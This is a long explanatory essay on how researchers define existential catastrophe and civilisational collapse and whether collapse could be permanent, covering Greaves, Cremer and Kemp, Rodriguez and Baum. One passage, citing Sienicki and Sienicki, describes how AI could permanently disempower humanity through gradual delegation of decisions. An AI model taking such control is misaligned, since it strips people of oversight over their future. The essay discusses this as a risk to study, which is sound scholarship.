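If an existential catastrophe is any event that leads to the loss of most of the future's value, then helping a stranger across a road could be one. The small delay could change when several people get home, and therefore which children they later conceive. A century later, one of the resulting descendants could become a dictator whose regime never ends.

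Greaves finds this result a little strange but not absurd. It doesn't follow that anyone should have refused to help, because refusing was just as likely to lead to a dictator by some other route. One way to avoid the result is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself. By this test, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was a catastrophe because the deaths were part of it, whereas the walk across the road only led to one. But the test also excludes the cases the definition is meant to capture, because most of what is lost in an early extinction is the long future that would have followed, which is not part of the event. Another way is to count only losses that follow from a reasonably predictable chain of causes. Greaves thinks a definition that goes that far might as well refer to expected value, which already depends on what people could foresee.

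### Loss of expected value

On this approach an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves writes the condition as an inequality. In slightly simplified notation it is:

E(V) − E(V after C) > α × [E(V) − E(V after X)]

V is the value of the future, and E(V) is its expected value as things stand. C is the event being assessed, such as a coup, and X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The left side is how much expected value the event removes, and the bracket on the right is how much extinction would remove. α (alpha) is the fraction of the loss from extinction that an event must reach to count as an existential catastrophe.

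Suppose that humanity's future is worth 100 points and extinction is worth 0. A dictatorship then takes over the world. It has an 80% chance of being permanent, which would make the future worth 5, and a 20% chance of ending, which would make it worth 90. The expected value after the takeover is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 90 = 22, so the takeover has removed 78 of the 100 points that extinction would have removed. This is an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 0.5, because 78 is more than 50, but not if α is 0.9, because 78 is less than 90.

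Greaves says that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable choice for α. Ord's remark that very little remains after an existential catastrophe suggests a figure nearer 90%. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about the dictatorship, and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe. They could at least see that they disagreed only about α.

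The inequality does not specify what "after C" means. It could mean taking the probabilities that the evidence supports now and adjusting them on the supposition that C occurs. Greaves compares two ways of making this adjustment, conditioning and counterfactual imaging. It could also refer to how people's expectations actually change once C has happened, but this reading gives bad results because nobody is left to have expectations after an extinction.

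Conditioning on an event means asking what you should believe on learning that it has happened. Imaging on it means asking what would happen if it came about and everything it does not cause stayed the same. For example, conditioning on a low barometer reading makes rain more probable, because a drop in the needle is evidence that rain is coming. Imaging on a low reading does not, because pushing the needle down with your finger would not bring rain.

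The distinction matters because of a case that Greaves calls secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the dictator's inner circle knows that advanced artificial intelligence has made the regime impossible to remove. Then the public finds out. It seems natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took power, and that the public only learned of it later.

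Conditioning gives a different answer. Suppose the values are the same as in the earlier example, but the public's evidence supports only a 20% chance that the regime is permanent. The expected value of the future is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 90, or 73. Proof that the regime is permanent lowers it to 5, a loss of 68 out of 73, or 93%, so learning the truth is itself an existential catastrophe even at α = 0.9. With imaging, the expected value remains 73. In the possible worlds where the regime is permanent, people now have proof of it. In the worlds where it is not, they have misleading proof, but the regime is no harder to remove than before, so the chances remain 20% and 80%.

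Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she says the result under conditioning is tolerable. Nobody could make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely, so the odd label would not lead anyone to waste money. Philosophers know the choice between imaging and conditioning from Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a small visible prize alone. Leaving the small prize is strong evidence that the large one is in the box, but does not cause it to be there.

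Imaging still leaves some difficulties. On the public's hopeful evidence, the event "a dictatorship takes over" lowers expected value only from 100 to 73, which is too small a loss at either threshold. The event "a dictatorship that nobody can remove takes over" lowers it from 100 to 5. Both phrases refer to the same coup, so whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much the description includes. Catastrophes that everyone already knows about are also a problem. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and all the evidence available in 2023 reflects this, supposing in 2023 that it began changes no probabilities and so does not lower expected value. Greaves suggests asking instead whether the takeover was a catastrophe on the evidence available before it happened.

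Both difficulties would disappear if the definition used objective chances instead of anyone's evidence. The chance that a regime lasts for ever can be close to 100% whether or not anyone knows it. But physics at the smallest scale may be deterministic, in which case the chance of whatever actually happens was always 100%, and no event could change it. Greaves therefore considers chances that apply when the world is described in everyday or political terms. President Kennedy, for example, reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. She sees no clear way to decide which level of description to use, such as psychology or social science, and for that reason mildly prefers a definition based on evidence.

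### What "potential" adds

Bostrom and Ord wrote of lost potential rather than lost expected value, and Greaves considers what "potential" could mean. If it means the best future still possible, hardly anything destroys it. She imagines a dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. With the same values as before, the future's expected value under the dictatorship is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 90, or 5.85, a loss of about 94%. Yet the best future still possible is worth 90, nearly as much as before. On a strict enough view of possibility, even after extinction the best future would still be possible, because a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom.

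Greaves recommends dropping "potential" from the formal definition because the remaining ways to define it also fail. One defines potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could from now on. This leaves out the futures that worry researchers, such as a permanent dictatorship, in which people will not or cannot act in the best way. The other weighs each future by its probability, which is the same as expected value.

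The table applies each reading to the dictatorship with an 80% chance of being permanent. For simplicity, it assumes that the future would certainly have been worth 100 without the dictatorship.

| What the definition measures | Before | After | Catastrophe at α = 0.5? | Catastrophe at α = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value, if the regime lasts | 100 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Actual value, if the regime ends | 100 | 90 | No | No |
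| Expected value | 100 | 22 | Yes | No |
| Best future still possible | 100 | 90 | No | No |

If the people did overthrow the regime, the expected-value definition would still class the takeover as a catastrophe at α = 0.5. Greaves can describe the escape as an "existential eucatastrophe", a term that Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt coined for an event that raises expected value about as much as a catastrophe lowers it. In the example, the escape raises expected value from 22 to 90. This fits how people would probably speak about such a history, saying that the takeover was worth almost any effort to prevent and that the world was then very lucky.

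Greaves adds the condition that the loss must be permanent. On her preferred definition, an existential catastrophe permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value. This excludes a case in which a sadist with enormous power creates so many tortured people in this century that their suffering outweighs everything good that could happen after 2200. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, but the sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal within a few decades. Nobody thinks this is a realistic danger, and Greaves would exclude it to keep the term focused on the cases researchers worry about. Torres had objected that permanence is too strict a condition, since a civilisation that lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered would not qualify. The objection has less force against Greaves, because her definition is based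 on expected value, which a tiny chance of a very late recovery would barely change.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Greaves makes the definition more exact, but the inequality can be applied only after someone has assigned a value to each future. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the people who did this for the field hold unusual moral views. Both worked in the field themselves, Carla Zoe Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism (the view that improving the far future is the main moral priority). They present this as an ideal type and accept that some publications that draw on it do not support every part, but they say the most widely read ones contain much of it. Their paper is older than Greaves's, but it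 covers the definitions of Bostrom and Ord and an earlier one based on expected value.

Cremer and Kemp give some evidence that these views are rare. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. Total utilitarians are a small part of that group. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties. The survey doesn't show how many other people would accept the association's ideas, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows that number. They also say that being unrepresentative does not make a view false. They argue that when philosophers disagree this much, it is risky to rely on one set of values, especially one favoured by rich donors and a few universities.

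Cremer and Kemp imagine a society that lives fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition, as worded, counts this as an existential catastrophe, along with a nuclear war that wipes out humanity in the near future. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find it bizarre to treat the two as morally equivalent. They make a similar objection to Ord, who counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality may see no reason to consider a long future without industry a disaster.

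Part of the objection can be answered. Two outcomes can belong to the same class without being equally bad. At α = 0.5, an event needs to be only half as bad as extinction to count. Greaves's definition also does not automatically make the billion-year society a catastrophe. For someone who values that society at 70 out of 100, humanity has lost 30% of what it could have had, which is too little to count at either threshold.

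A total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's estimates would reach a very different verdict. If humanity stays on Earth, a low estimate of the number of future people is about 10^16 (ten million billion). Bostrom has calculated that computers built from the matter in our region of the universe could run 10^38 conscious minds in every century. On this view, a billion good years on Earth are worth almost nothing by comparison. Cremer and Kemp's objection therefore succeeds against Bostrom's 2013 classes, which require technological maturity, but against Ord and Greaves it is an objection to the values that researchers put into the definition. Cremer and Kemp reply that this is worse in practice, because Bostrom at least stated his values openly, while values can go unnoticed in a definition that looks neutral. They point out that Ord's last chapter describes humanity's potential largely in terms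 of settling space and improving on human nature.

Ord proposes postponing disagreements about values. Humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level and then spend a long time deciding together what to do with its future, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp argue that this plan is circular, because people cannot tell whether they have made humanity's potential safe until they know what it consists of, which is what they are meant to work out during the Long Reflection. They grant that the circularity does not matter for some dangers. Almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would spoil nearly every future that anyone might choose. But a ban on a new technology might look like safety to one person and the end of human progress to another, so reducing such risks means choosing between values before the Long Reflection.

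They also complain that the definitions are too vague for a proper risk assessment, leaving open how much potential must be lost, how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable an outcome must be before anyone should take it seriously. Greaves answers the first question with α, which she leaves vague deliberately because the concept itself is vague. A researcher can still choose and publish a value for α, and others can check whether a different value would change the result. Her definition also partly answers the second question, since it counts a small chance of recovery in proportion to its probability. The third question is about which risks deserve attention, which a definition of catastrophe cannot settle.

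As a first step, Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four parts. In the case of a large nuclear war, catastrophic risk covers how likely the war is and how many people it would kill, and extinction risk covers whether the survivors would then die out. What they call extinction ethics concerns whether it would be bad if they did. Existential ethics concerns whether a surviving society without advanced technology would have lost something important. Scientists can work on the first two parts without waiting for philosophers to settle the others. The division would also prevent a common mistake in newspapers, which have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years as the chance of human extinction. His estimate also includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

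Greaves considered a related proposal from Ord and Cotton-Barratt, who suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition, with no reference to value, might have advantages, for instance in scientific settings where explicit value judgements are unwelcome. She was not convinced, because the only such definitions available are about extinction and leave out the permanent dictatorship. She would keep a value-based definition for deciding which events to study, and then have researchers analyse those events in less value-laden terms. In practice this is close to what Cremer and Kemp want, since they also accept that the four inquiries will sometimes overlap. But Greaves would begin by asking which outcomes are bad enough to matter, while Cremer and Kemp would let scientists begin with catastrophe and extinction, whose badness fewer people dispute.

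### Democratic control

The choice of definition affects policy as well as research. If failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, so is permanently giving up dangerous technologies. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap, because most of the estimated risk comes from new technology, yet on Bostrom's definition humanity can avoid catastrophe only by developing more of it. The usual compromise is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict years ahead which inventions will be safe, and do not see why adjusting how fast many technologies develop would be easier than banning a few.

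Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do in the name of preventing extinction. Bostrom has argued that if a future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation, only ubiquitous surveillance, preventive policing and effective global governance might protect against the whole range of such dangers. In one version, everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor with help from artificial intelligence. Defenders can call this a thought experiment about a hypothetical world. Cremer and Kemp respond that Bostrom published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted it in a popular talk. They cite nuclear weapons as a precedent, since these led the United States to give the president alone the power to start a nuclear war. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency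 powers had higher death tolls, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That result is only suggestive, because a government may take more powers when a disaster is worse in ways the study did not measure.

Cremer and Kemp think the most important remedy is to let many more people decide which risks are worth taking. They want researchers to survey the public about the futures it prefers, and citizens' assemblies to debate the question. Proposals for reducing risk would go to such assemblies and wait for ordinary citizens to approve them. Research centres would recruit people with different beliefs and backgrounds, have flatter hierarchies and avoid conflicts of interest. They define democracy as equal power over decisions, exercised through both discussion and some way of adding up preferences, such as majority voting. They treat it as a matter of degree, so existing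 governments can fall well short of it.

They argue first from fairness, since everyone would bear the consequences. They also argue that diverse groups make better judgements. Lu Hong and Scott Page used mathematics and computer models to show that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group of individually better ones. The political theorist Hélène Landemore built on this to argue that democracies should make fewer mistakes than governments run by a few people. Finally, they argue that democracy guards against extreme measures, because voters are unlikely to accept a plan that would sacrifice many of them. They note that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change.

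The argument about accuracy is weaker than the one about safeguards, which requires only that voters refuse to be sacrificed, even if they are not wise. The problem-solvers in Hong and Page's models share a goal and differ only in how they search for it, whereas the disagreement over existential catastrophe is about which goal to have. A diverse assembly might be better at predicting whether a pathogen will spread without being any better at judging whether a low-technology future would be a tragedy. A vote also cannot include people who are not yet born, although they have the most at stake if the longtermists are right.

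Cremer and Kemp argue that the field already has influence, in reply to another possible objection, that researchers only explore ideas and leave decisions to politicians. A report by the United Nations secretary-general discussed existential risks, Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was British prime minister, and a London think tank passes researchers' recommendations to the government.

### Mass violence that humanity survives

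*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects to what the definitions leave out, whereas Cremer and Kemp object to what they include. Bostrom classes genocide as a "local terminal" risk because it destroys a people rather than humanity. He classes world wars, mass enslavement and the Black Death as endurable, and wrote that from the point of view of humanity as a whole, even the worst of these disasters are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter condemns this view as callous and as close to excusing the suffering of oppressed peoples because something called humanity carried on.

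Bostrom had anticipated part of the complaint. He wrote that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or minor, and that a disaster humanity survives can still be terminal for persecuted groups. His classes sort disasters by how many people they affect and whether recovery is possible, and someone can use them without believing that smaller disasters matter less. But he also claimed that past disasters have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or the long-term fate of the species. In 2013 he pointed out that two world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible in a chart of world population, but the chart cannot establish his claim because it shows only how many people are alive, not how they live. Cremer and Kemp add that whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's course is one of the great unanswered questions of history.

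*Calamity Theory* also argues that genocide meets Bostrom's own test, because those who commit it want to remove some ways of being human from the world forever and impose new rules on everyone who is left. The philosopher Hannah Arendt described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. On this argument, if they succeeded, they would permanently limit what humanity could become, which is half of Bostrom's definition. This is persuasive for a regime that intends to rule the whole world and might succeed, but Bostrom's definition already covers that case, because he excluded only an empire that fell after a decade. The argument is less persuasive for a genocide in one region. The loss of a people and its culture is permanent, but calling it the loss of most of humanity's potential requires the view that each culture is irreplaceable and that no amount of later flourishing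 can make up for its loss. Some people hold that view, and they could use it in Greaves's inequality as easily as a utilitarian can use numbers of future minds.

The complaint is stronger as a criticism of how researchers spend their time. In March 2020 a search of the Scopus database found 100 papers on "human extinction" and 7,166 on "genocide", but according to *Calamity Theory* existential risk researchers had hardly used the genocide literature. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte has pointed out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the collapsing ecosystems, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that other people fear from climate change. Descendants of the people who survived the collapse of the Americas' native population after 1492 know something about living through such a loss, but researchers have no reason to ask them if their definition ranks that collapse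 as merely local.

### Several endpoints instead of one

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves each put extinction, collapse and dystopia under one heading and treat them as comparable losses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how artificial intelligence could lead to disaster, instead proposes distinguishing three endpoints of existential catastrophe. The first is human extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. The second is irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacities needed to rebuild a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to regain it.

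The list resembles Ord's extinction, unrecovered collapse and permanent dystopia, but here each endpoint needs its own evidence. An event could wreck the global economy without causing civilisation to collapse, and civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, since people are scattered across the world and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. A claim of permanence must also explain what would prevent recovery, because a society that has not recovered after two hundred years may still recover later. Disempowerment might not involve a disaster. People could hand over decisions to automated systems one at a time, each time for good reasons, until they could no longer take any of them back.

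Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the three probabilities, because the endpoints may share causes or overlap. Suppose that after some failure humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each endpoint. If the three were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Depending on how they are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against combining estimates that cover different periods or define the endpoints differently.

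Sienicki and Sienicki also separate an outcome from the chance of it. A low probability of survival does not count as extinction, nor does a low probability of recovery count as irreversible collapse. For Greaves, the dictatorship with an 80% chance of lasting for ever would be an existential catastrophe on the day it took power, if α were 0.5. For Sienicki and Sienicki, there would be an 80% chance on that day of reaching an endpoint, provided that the regime deprived humanity as a whole of any real influence. Their definition avoids the puzzle of the stranger at the roadside, because an endpoint is a condition of the world, not the event that caused it. The drawback is that nobody living under the regime could be sure that the endpoint had been reached, since they would have to know that the regime would never end.

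Splitting the concept makes the value judgements easier to see but does not remove them. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as existential only if it destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential, so Cremer and Kemp could ask them what that potential is, as they asked Ord. Sienicki and Sienicki class extinction as existential because they assume that no worthwhile successors would carry on, and they say that anyone who allows for successors would have to revise the classification. They also accept that someone must judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count when people lose control of their future. Their list of existential catastrophes would still exclude a genocide that left the rest of humanity in control.

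## What counts as the collapse of civilisation, and whether it could be permanent

Extinction means that no one is left alive. Collapse is harder to recognise because a society can lose some parts and keep others. A government may fall while people keep farming, or long-distance trade may stop while people keep their language, religion and laws. Anyone who claims that a civilisation collapsed has to say what disappeared, how quickly, over how large an area, and who was worse off. Existential risk researchers also want to know whether a collapse could be permanent.

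### Rival definitions

Many archaeologists start from the work of the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity (cited in Roman 2023, *Theories and Models*, in *The Era of Global Risk*). Complexity means roughly how many specialised jobs, ranks and layers of government a society has. If a kingdom's provinces stop obeying the capital and its scribes and tax officials disappear, the kingdom has collapsed in this sense even if hardly anyone has died.

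Other archaeologists and historians prefer the term "transformation" to "collapse". Rulers leave most of the monuments and written records, so the end of a dynasty can look like the end of a people. *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* (Baum, 2018) lists the Maya among the regional civilisations that collapsed, along with the Akkadian Empire and the Old and New Kingdoms of Egypt. Yet millions of people speak Mayan languages today. Both descriptions can be true, because a society can lose its cities and kings while its culture and descendants survive.

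Systems researchers define collapse by a change in how the whole system works. *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh, 2014) treats a global catastrophe as crossing a large and damaging threshold in the human system. Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand disturbances and remain in the same general state, as a country does when it rebuilds after an earthquake. Past the threshold, the system would settle into a different state instead of returning to the old one.

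Nobody knows where the thresholds are, so Baum and Handoh work with the probability of crossing one. They also give nature and humanity separate thresholds. Disrupting the global phosphorus cycle, for example, could greatly harm ecosystems without being a catastrophe for people. The definition is precise in theory but difficult to apply in advance because, as Baum admits, it is hard to say how severe an event global civilisation could endure.

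Luisa Rodriguez, whose essays for the Effective Altruism Forum study the aftermath of collapse, uses a test that is easier to check. She counts an event as a civilisational collapse if nearly all of the world's critical systems fail at once for more than six months. These systems are industrial farming, water supply, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. A system has failed if it produces little or none of its usual output.

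Neither test requires the loss to be permanent, but an existential catastrophe must be permanent. The Future of Life Institute's definition of existential risk, which Sundaram and Mani quote, covers disasters that kill much of the world's population and leave the survivors without the means to rebuild current living standards. This is a demanding standard for recovery, but Sienicki and Sienicki say a society can recover without recreating today's institutions and technologies.

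### The fall of the western Roman Empire

In 476 a general deposed the last Roman emperor in Italy. By then the western empire had lost most of its provinces, its professional army and much of its tax revenue. In Britain, towns had emptied and coins had largely gone out of use, but more survived elsewhere. Gothic kings in Italy kept Roman officials and Roman law, the Church kept its bishops and Latin, and the eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453.

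| Definition | What has to happen | Did the western empire collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Tainter | Rapid, significant loss of social and political complexity | Yes, most clearly in Britain |
| Transformation | Institutions and culture change but continue | No, except in some regions |
| Baum and Handoh | The global human system crosses a damaging threshold | No, though a regional version of the test would probably give a yes |
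| Rodriguez | Nearly all critical systems fail worldwide for over six months | No |
| Existential risk research | Civilisation never recovers | No |

The definitions also don't specify whether ordinary people were worse off. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the critique of the techno-utopian approach, argues in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many of them benefited from collapse. According to a review in The Tyee (2025), a Canadian news site, Kemp reports that people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. Some collapses brought violence and hunger, but in others the main change was that tax collection ended.

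Taller skeletons are good evidence of how well people who grew up after the fall ate, but little evidence of how many died during it. A smaller population has more land per person, so survivors can eat better after a terrible disaster. Rodriguez cites an estimate that the Black Death, though a catastrophe for Europeans, left some survivors with up to twice the resources they had before.

### How long states last

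Kemp calls states that rest on the threat of violence "Goliaths", and includes Russia, China and the United States among them. According to the Kirkus Reviews notice of *Goliath's Curse*, he puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of the largest states at 155. If the risk of ending were the same every year, a state with an average lifespan of 326 years would have about a 74% chance of surviving the next century, and one with an average of 155 years would have about a 52% chance. These percentages are only a rough guide, because states may become more fragile or more secure as they age.

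A state can also end through conquest, partition or peaceful union, sometimes with little effect on daily life. The averages therefore show how long governments last, not how often societies lose their complexity. Reports of the dataset's size also differ. Penguin's page for *Goliath's Curse* (2025) gives the figure as more than 440 societal lifespans, while Peace Magazine's review of the book (2026) puts it at more than 300 states. Some of the societies may not have been states, which would explain the difference.

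Kemp blames oligarchy for these failures. He argues that hunter-gatherer groups could split up and come together again as conditions changed, but farming allowed a few people to make others work for them. Publishers Weekly's review of *Goliath's Curse* describes one piece of his evidence, the deformed knees and toes of women who spent hours grinding grain. The Tyee traces much of Kemp's analysis to the historian Peter Turchin, who argues that societies tend to collapse when elites compete with one another and the gap between rich and poor widens.

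Publishers Weekly called the book "brilliant" and Kirkus gave it a starred review. Peace Magazine was more reserved. It described the book as an all-encompassing grand narrative and noted, as Kemp himself does, that 99.99% of the people of these millennia are missing from the historical record. This makes any claim about who suffered difficult to test. The rich left the laments for fallen cities, which may exaggerate the harm, but the poor who starved left no record. Inequality is also common in states that survive, so finding it before a collapse doesn't show that it was the cause. Baum says historical collapses generally had a mix of social and environmental causes, and that the evidence is often thin. Researchers still dispute, for instance, whether drought helped to destroy the Akkadian Empire.

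Even if Kemp is right about the past, his examples of collapses that turned out well may be a poor guide to a collapse today. Roman peasants could grow food without help from the state. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out that most people now depend for food and water on systems they could not replace on their own. If those systems stopped, subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, who are now among the world's poorest people, might be among the best off.

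### From collapse to extinction

A collapse could be permanent because everyone eventually dies or because the survivors never rebuild. *A singular chain of events* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009) describes a scenario for the first outcome. A series of disasters first kills a large part of humanity within a few years. Civilisation and its technology then regress, and the population falls further. Finally, the remaining people are no longer equipped to handle global environmental changes, and the last human suffocates by the year 3000.

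The scenario illustrates how a disaster that people survive could still lead to extinction, but it cannot establish how likely that is. Baum and colleagues find it fairly reassuring, because so much has to go wrong for humanity to go extinct without a single decisive event. They consider this reasoning compelling but add that unprecedented catastrophes are difficult to assess.

Rodriguez reached a similar conclusion by considering three disasters of increasing severity. She thought humanity was exceedingly unlikely to die out within about a generation if half the population died and the infrastructure and climate were unharmed. She called extinction very unlikely if 90% died in a nuclear war that darkened the sky, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. She thought extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000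 and 8,000.

Her main reason is that survivors would have time to learn. Food in shops and warehouses could keep a reduced population alive for one to ten years. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects at least 50 million people to have the skills and resources to manage without modern systems. As evidence against her view, she describes fit, well-supplied European explorers who died in places where local people thrived. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did.

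Survivors would also be scattered. If eight million people remained in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. The chance rises to 45% with 80 groups of 100,000, and to 92% with eight groups of a million. But Rodriguez finds it implausible that such large groups would each be 99% likely to die out.

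The result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. If there is a 10% chance of some further event that kills every group, such as a lasting change in the climate that makes farming impossible everywhere, the risk of extinction is at least 10% however many groups there are. Tonn and MacGregor's final stage is an event of this kind. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked.

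A group also needs enough members to have healthy descendants. The minimum viable population is the smallest isolated population with a high chance of lasting for many generations. Baum and colleagues report estimates for humans from 150 to 40,000. They also note that perhaps 70 people founded the populations of the Americas, and a similar number founded those of Polynesia. Those founders had healthy land to spread into, but a few hundred people on a small island might last for generations and then die out in an epidemic, storm or feud.

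### Farming and industry a second time

*How long until recovery after collapse*, part of a continuing review of research on societal collapse, divides recovery into three transitions: from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, then to a pre-industrial society, and finally to an industrial one. Survivors who kept farming would need to make only the last one or two.

Farming seems the easier step to repeat. People in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, so Rodriguez infers that it needs little more than a stable, mild climate. Baum and colleagues are less sure that such a climate is common. Humans have had roughly their present mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years, but farming began in only one of the three warm periods in the last 300,000 years. This suggests that about a third of warm periods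 are suitable, though three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. Greenhouse gases may prolong the current warm period by tens or hundreds of thousands of years, but the climate would be hotter than the one in which farming began.

Survivors would have advantages the first farmers lacked, including crops improved over thousands of years and books on how to grow them. These would help most early on, before the seeds die and people forget, while worn-out soil would improve with time. Baum and colleagues expect the accessible deposits of phosphorus, an essential fertiliser, to be largely depleted, but Rodriguez argues that phosphorus will not meaningfully limit farming for several centuries and that crushed bones could supply small farms.

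Industry is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once. That doesn't prove it was a fluke, because by the eighteenth century ideas and goods travelled so widely that other countries copied Britain before they could industrialise independently. Rodriguez describes three academic views. Some academics think growing markets were enough, and that the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, could have industrialised with better luck. Others think abundant natural resources were also essential. A third group thinks industrialisation also required institutions and a culture that reward invention, which would make Britain's case rarer still.

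The effect of depleted fuels depends on which school is right. Miners took the coal nearest the surface first, so survivors could dig out less with simple tools. If cheap coal was necessary, as the second and third schools hold, a second industrial revolution might take much longer or never come. Charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal, and ruined cities would provide smelted metal. Rodriguez expects scarcer resources to slow recovery, but expects leftover goods and knowledge to speed it up by more.

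Rodriguez's estimate starts from an average gap of 10,000 years between farming and industry, or 90,000 years on a pessimistic view. She then assumes that surviving books, tools and skills would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. Recovery would then take roughly 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic view. She puts the annual risk of extinction from natural causes at 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. At that rate, humanity has a 99.99% chance of lasting 100 years and about a 96% chance of lasting 33,000. She puts the overall chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%.

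The calculation behind these percentages assumes that people will industrialise again if they survive long enough, so only a natural disaster that kills everyone can prevent recovery. It leaves out the possibility that industrialising requires easily mined coal that no longer exists, or that a hotter climate prevents large-scale farming. Rodriguez has since warned that the essay is a rough draft, written in 2019 and 2020, and that parts of it are likely to be substantially wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years.

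The percentages also cover only a single collapse. A rebuilt civilisation may destroy itself too if it reinvents nuclear weapons. If the chance of recovery were 97% each time, humanity would have a 74% chance of recovering from ten successive collapses, and each rebuilt civilisation might leave less fuel and ore for the next.

### A collapse with no outside

When earlier civilisations fell, others continued elsewhere. Western Europeans later recovered much Greek learning from Byzantine and Arabic scholars, who had never lost it. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no such neighbours. Baum adds that the close links between modern societies can either increase or reduce their resilience. Trade lets one region help another after a disaster, but it can also spread a failure around the world. Regional collapses therefore give some evidence of how people cope when a state disappears, but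 hardly any of how likely recovery from a global collapse would be.

Whether a collapse could be permanent affects which disasters deserve the most attention. The Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*. Even a recovery that took 33,000 years would use up only about 0.003% of that time, so whether civilisation recovers matters much more for the long-term future than when it does. Some philosophers have argued that extinction is categorically worse than disasters that leave survivors. Baum replies that this argument assumes a full recovery, and that the assumption lacks empirical support. Suppose that a global collapse is ten times as likely as direct extinction. Permanent collapse would then be about a third as likely as direct extinction if 3% of collapses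 were permanent, and three times as likely if 30% were.

People can also change the odds of recovery before a disaster. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modelling study of civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, describes recovery by the fraction of knowledge, technology and resources that survives a collapse and the delay before rebuilding. A civilisation that functions for 300 years and then lies in ruins for 100 is productive 75% of the time. Halving the delay would raise that to about 86%. The study recommends collections of essential knowledge for survivors, and cites the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which holds more than a million seed samples, as a way to preserve crops.

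Seeds are useful only to people who live long enough to plant them. Baum cites an estimate that existing food stocks could support the world's population for four to seven months, while smoke from a nuclear war could disrupt harvests for years. Larger stockpiles are expensive and take food from people who need it now. Baum sees more promise in producing food without sunlight, using energy from wood, fossil fuels or nuclear power, because these methods would work in a disaster of any length and cost little beforehand. When he wrote in 2018, they still lacked the technical development and institutional support they might need. How much effort to put into preparing depends partly on how probable the danger is, and *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) sets out six levels of response, from doing nothing to organising whole economies around preventing extinction.

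## How hazards and weak systems combine into a catastrophe

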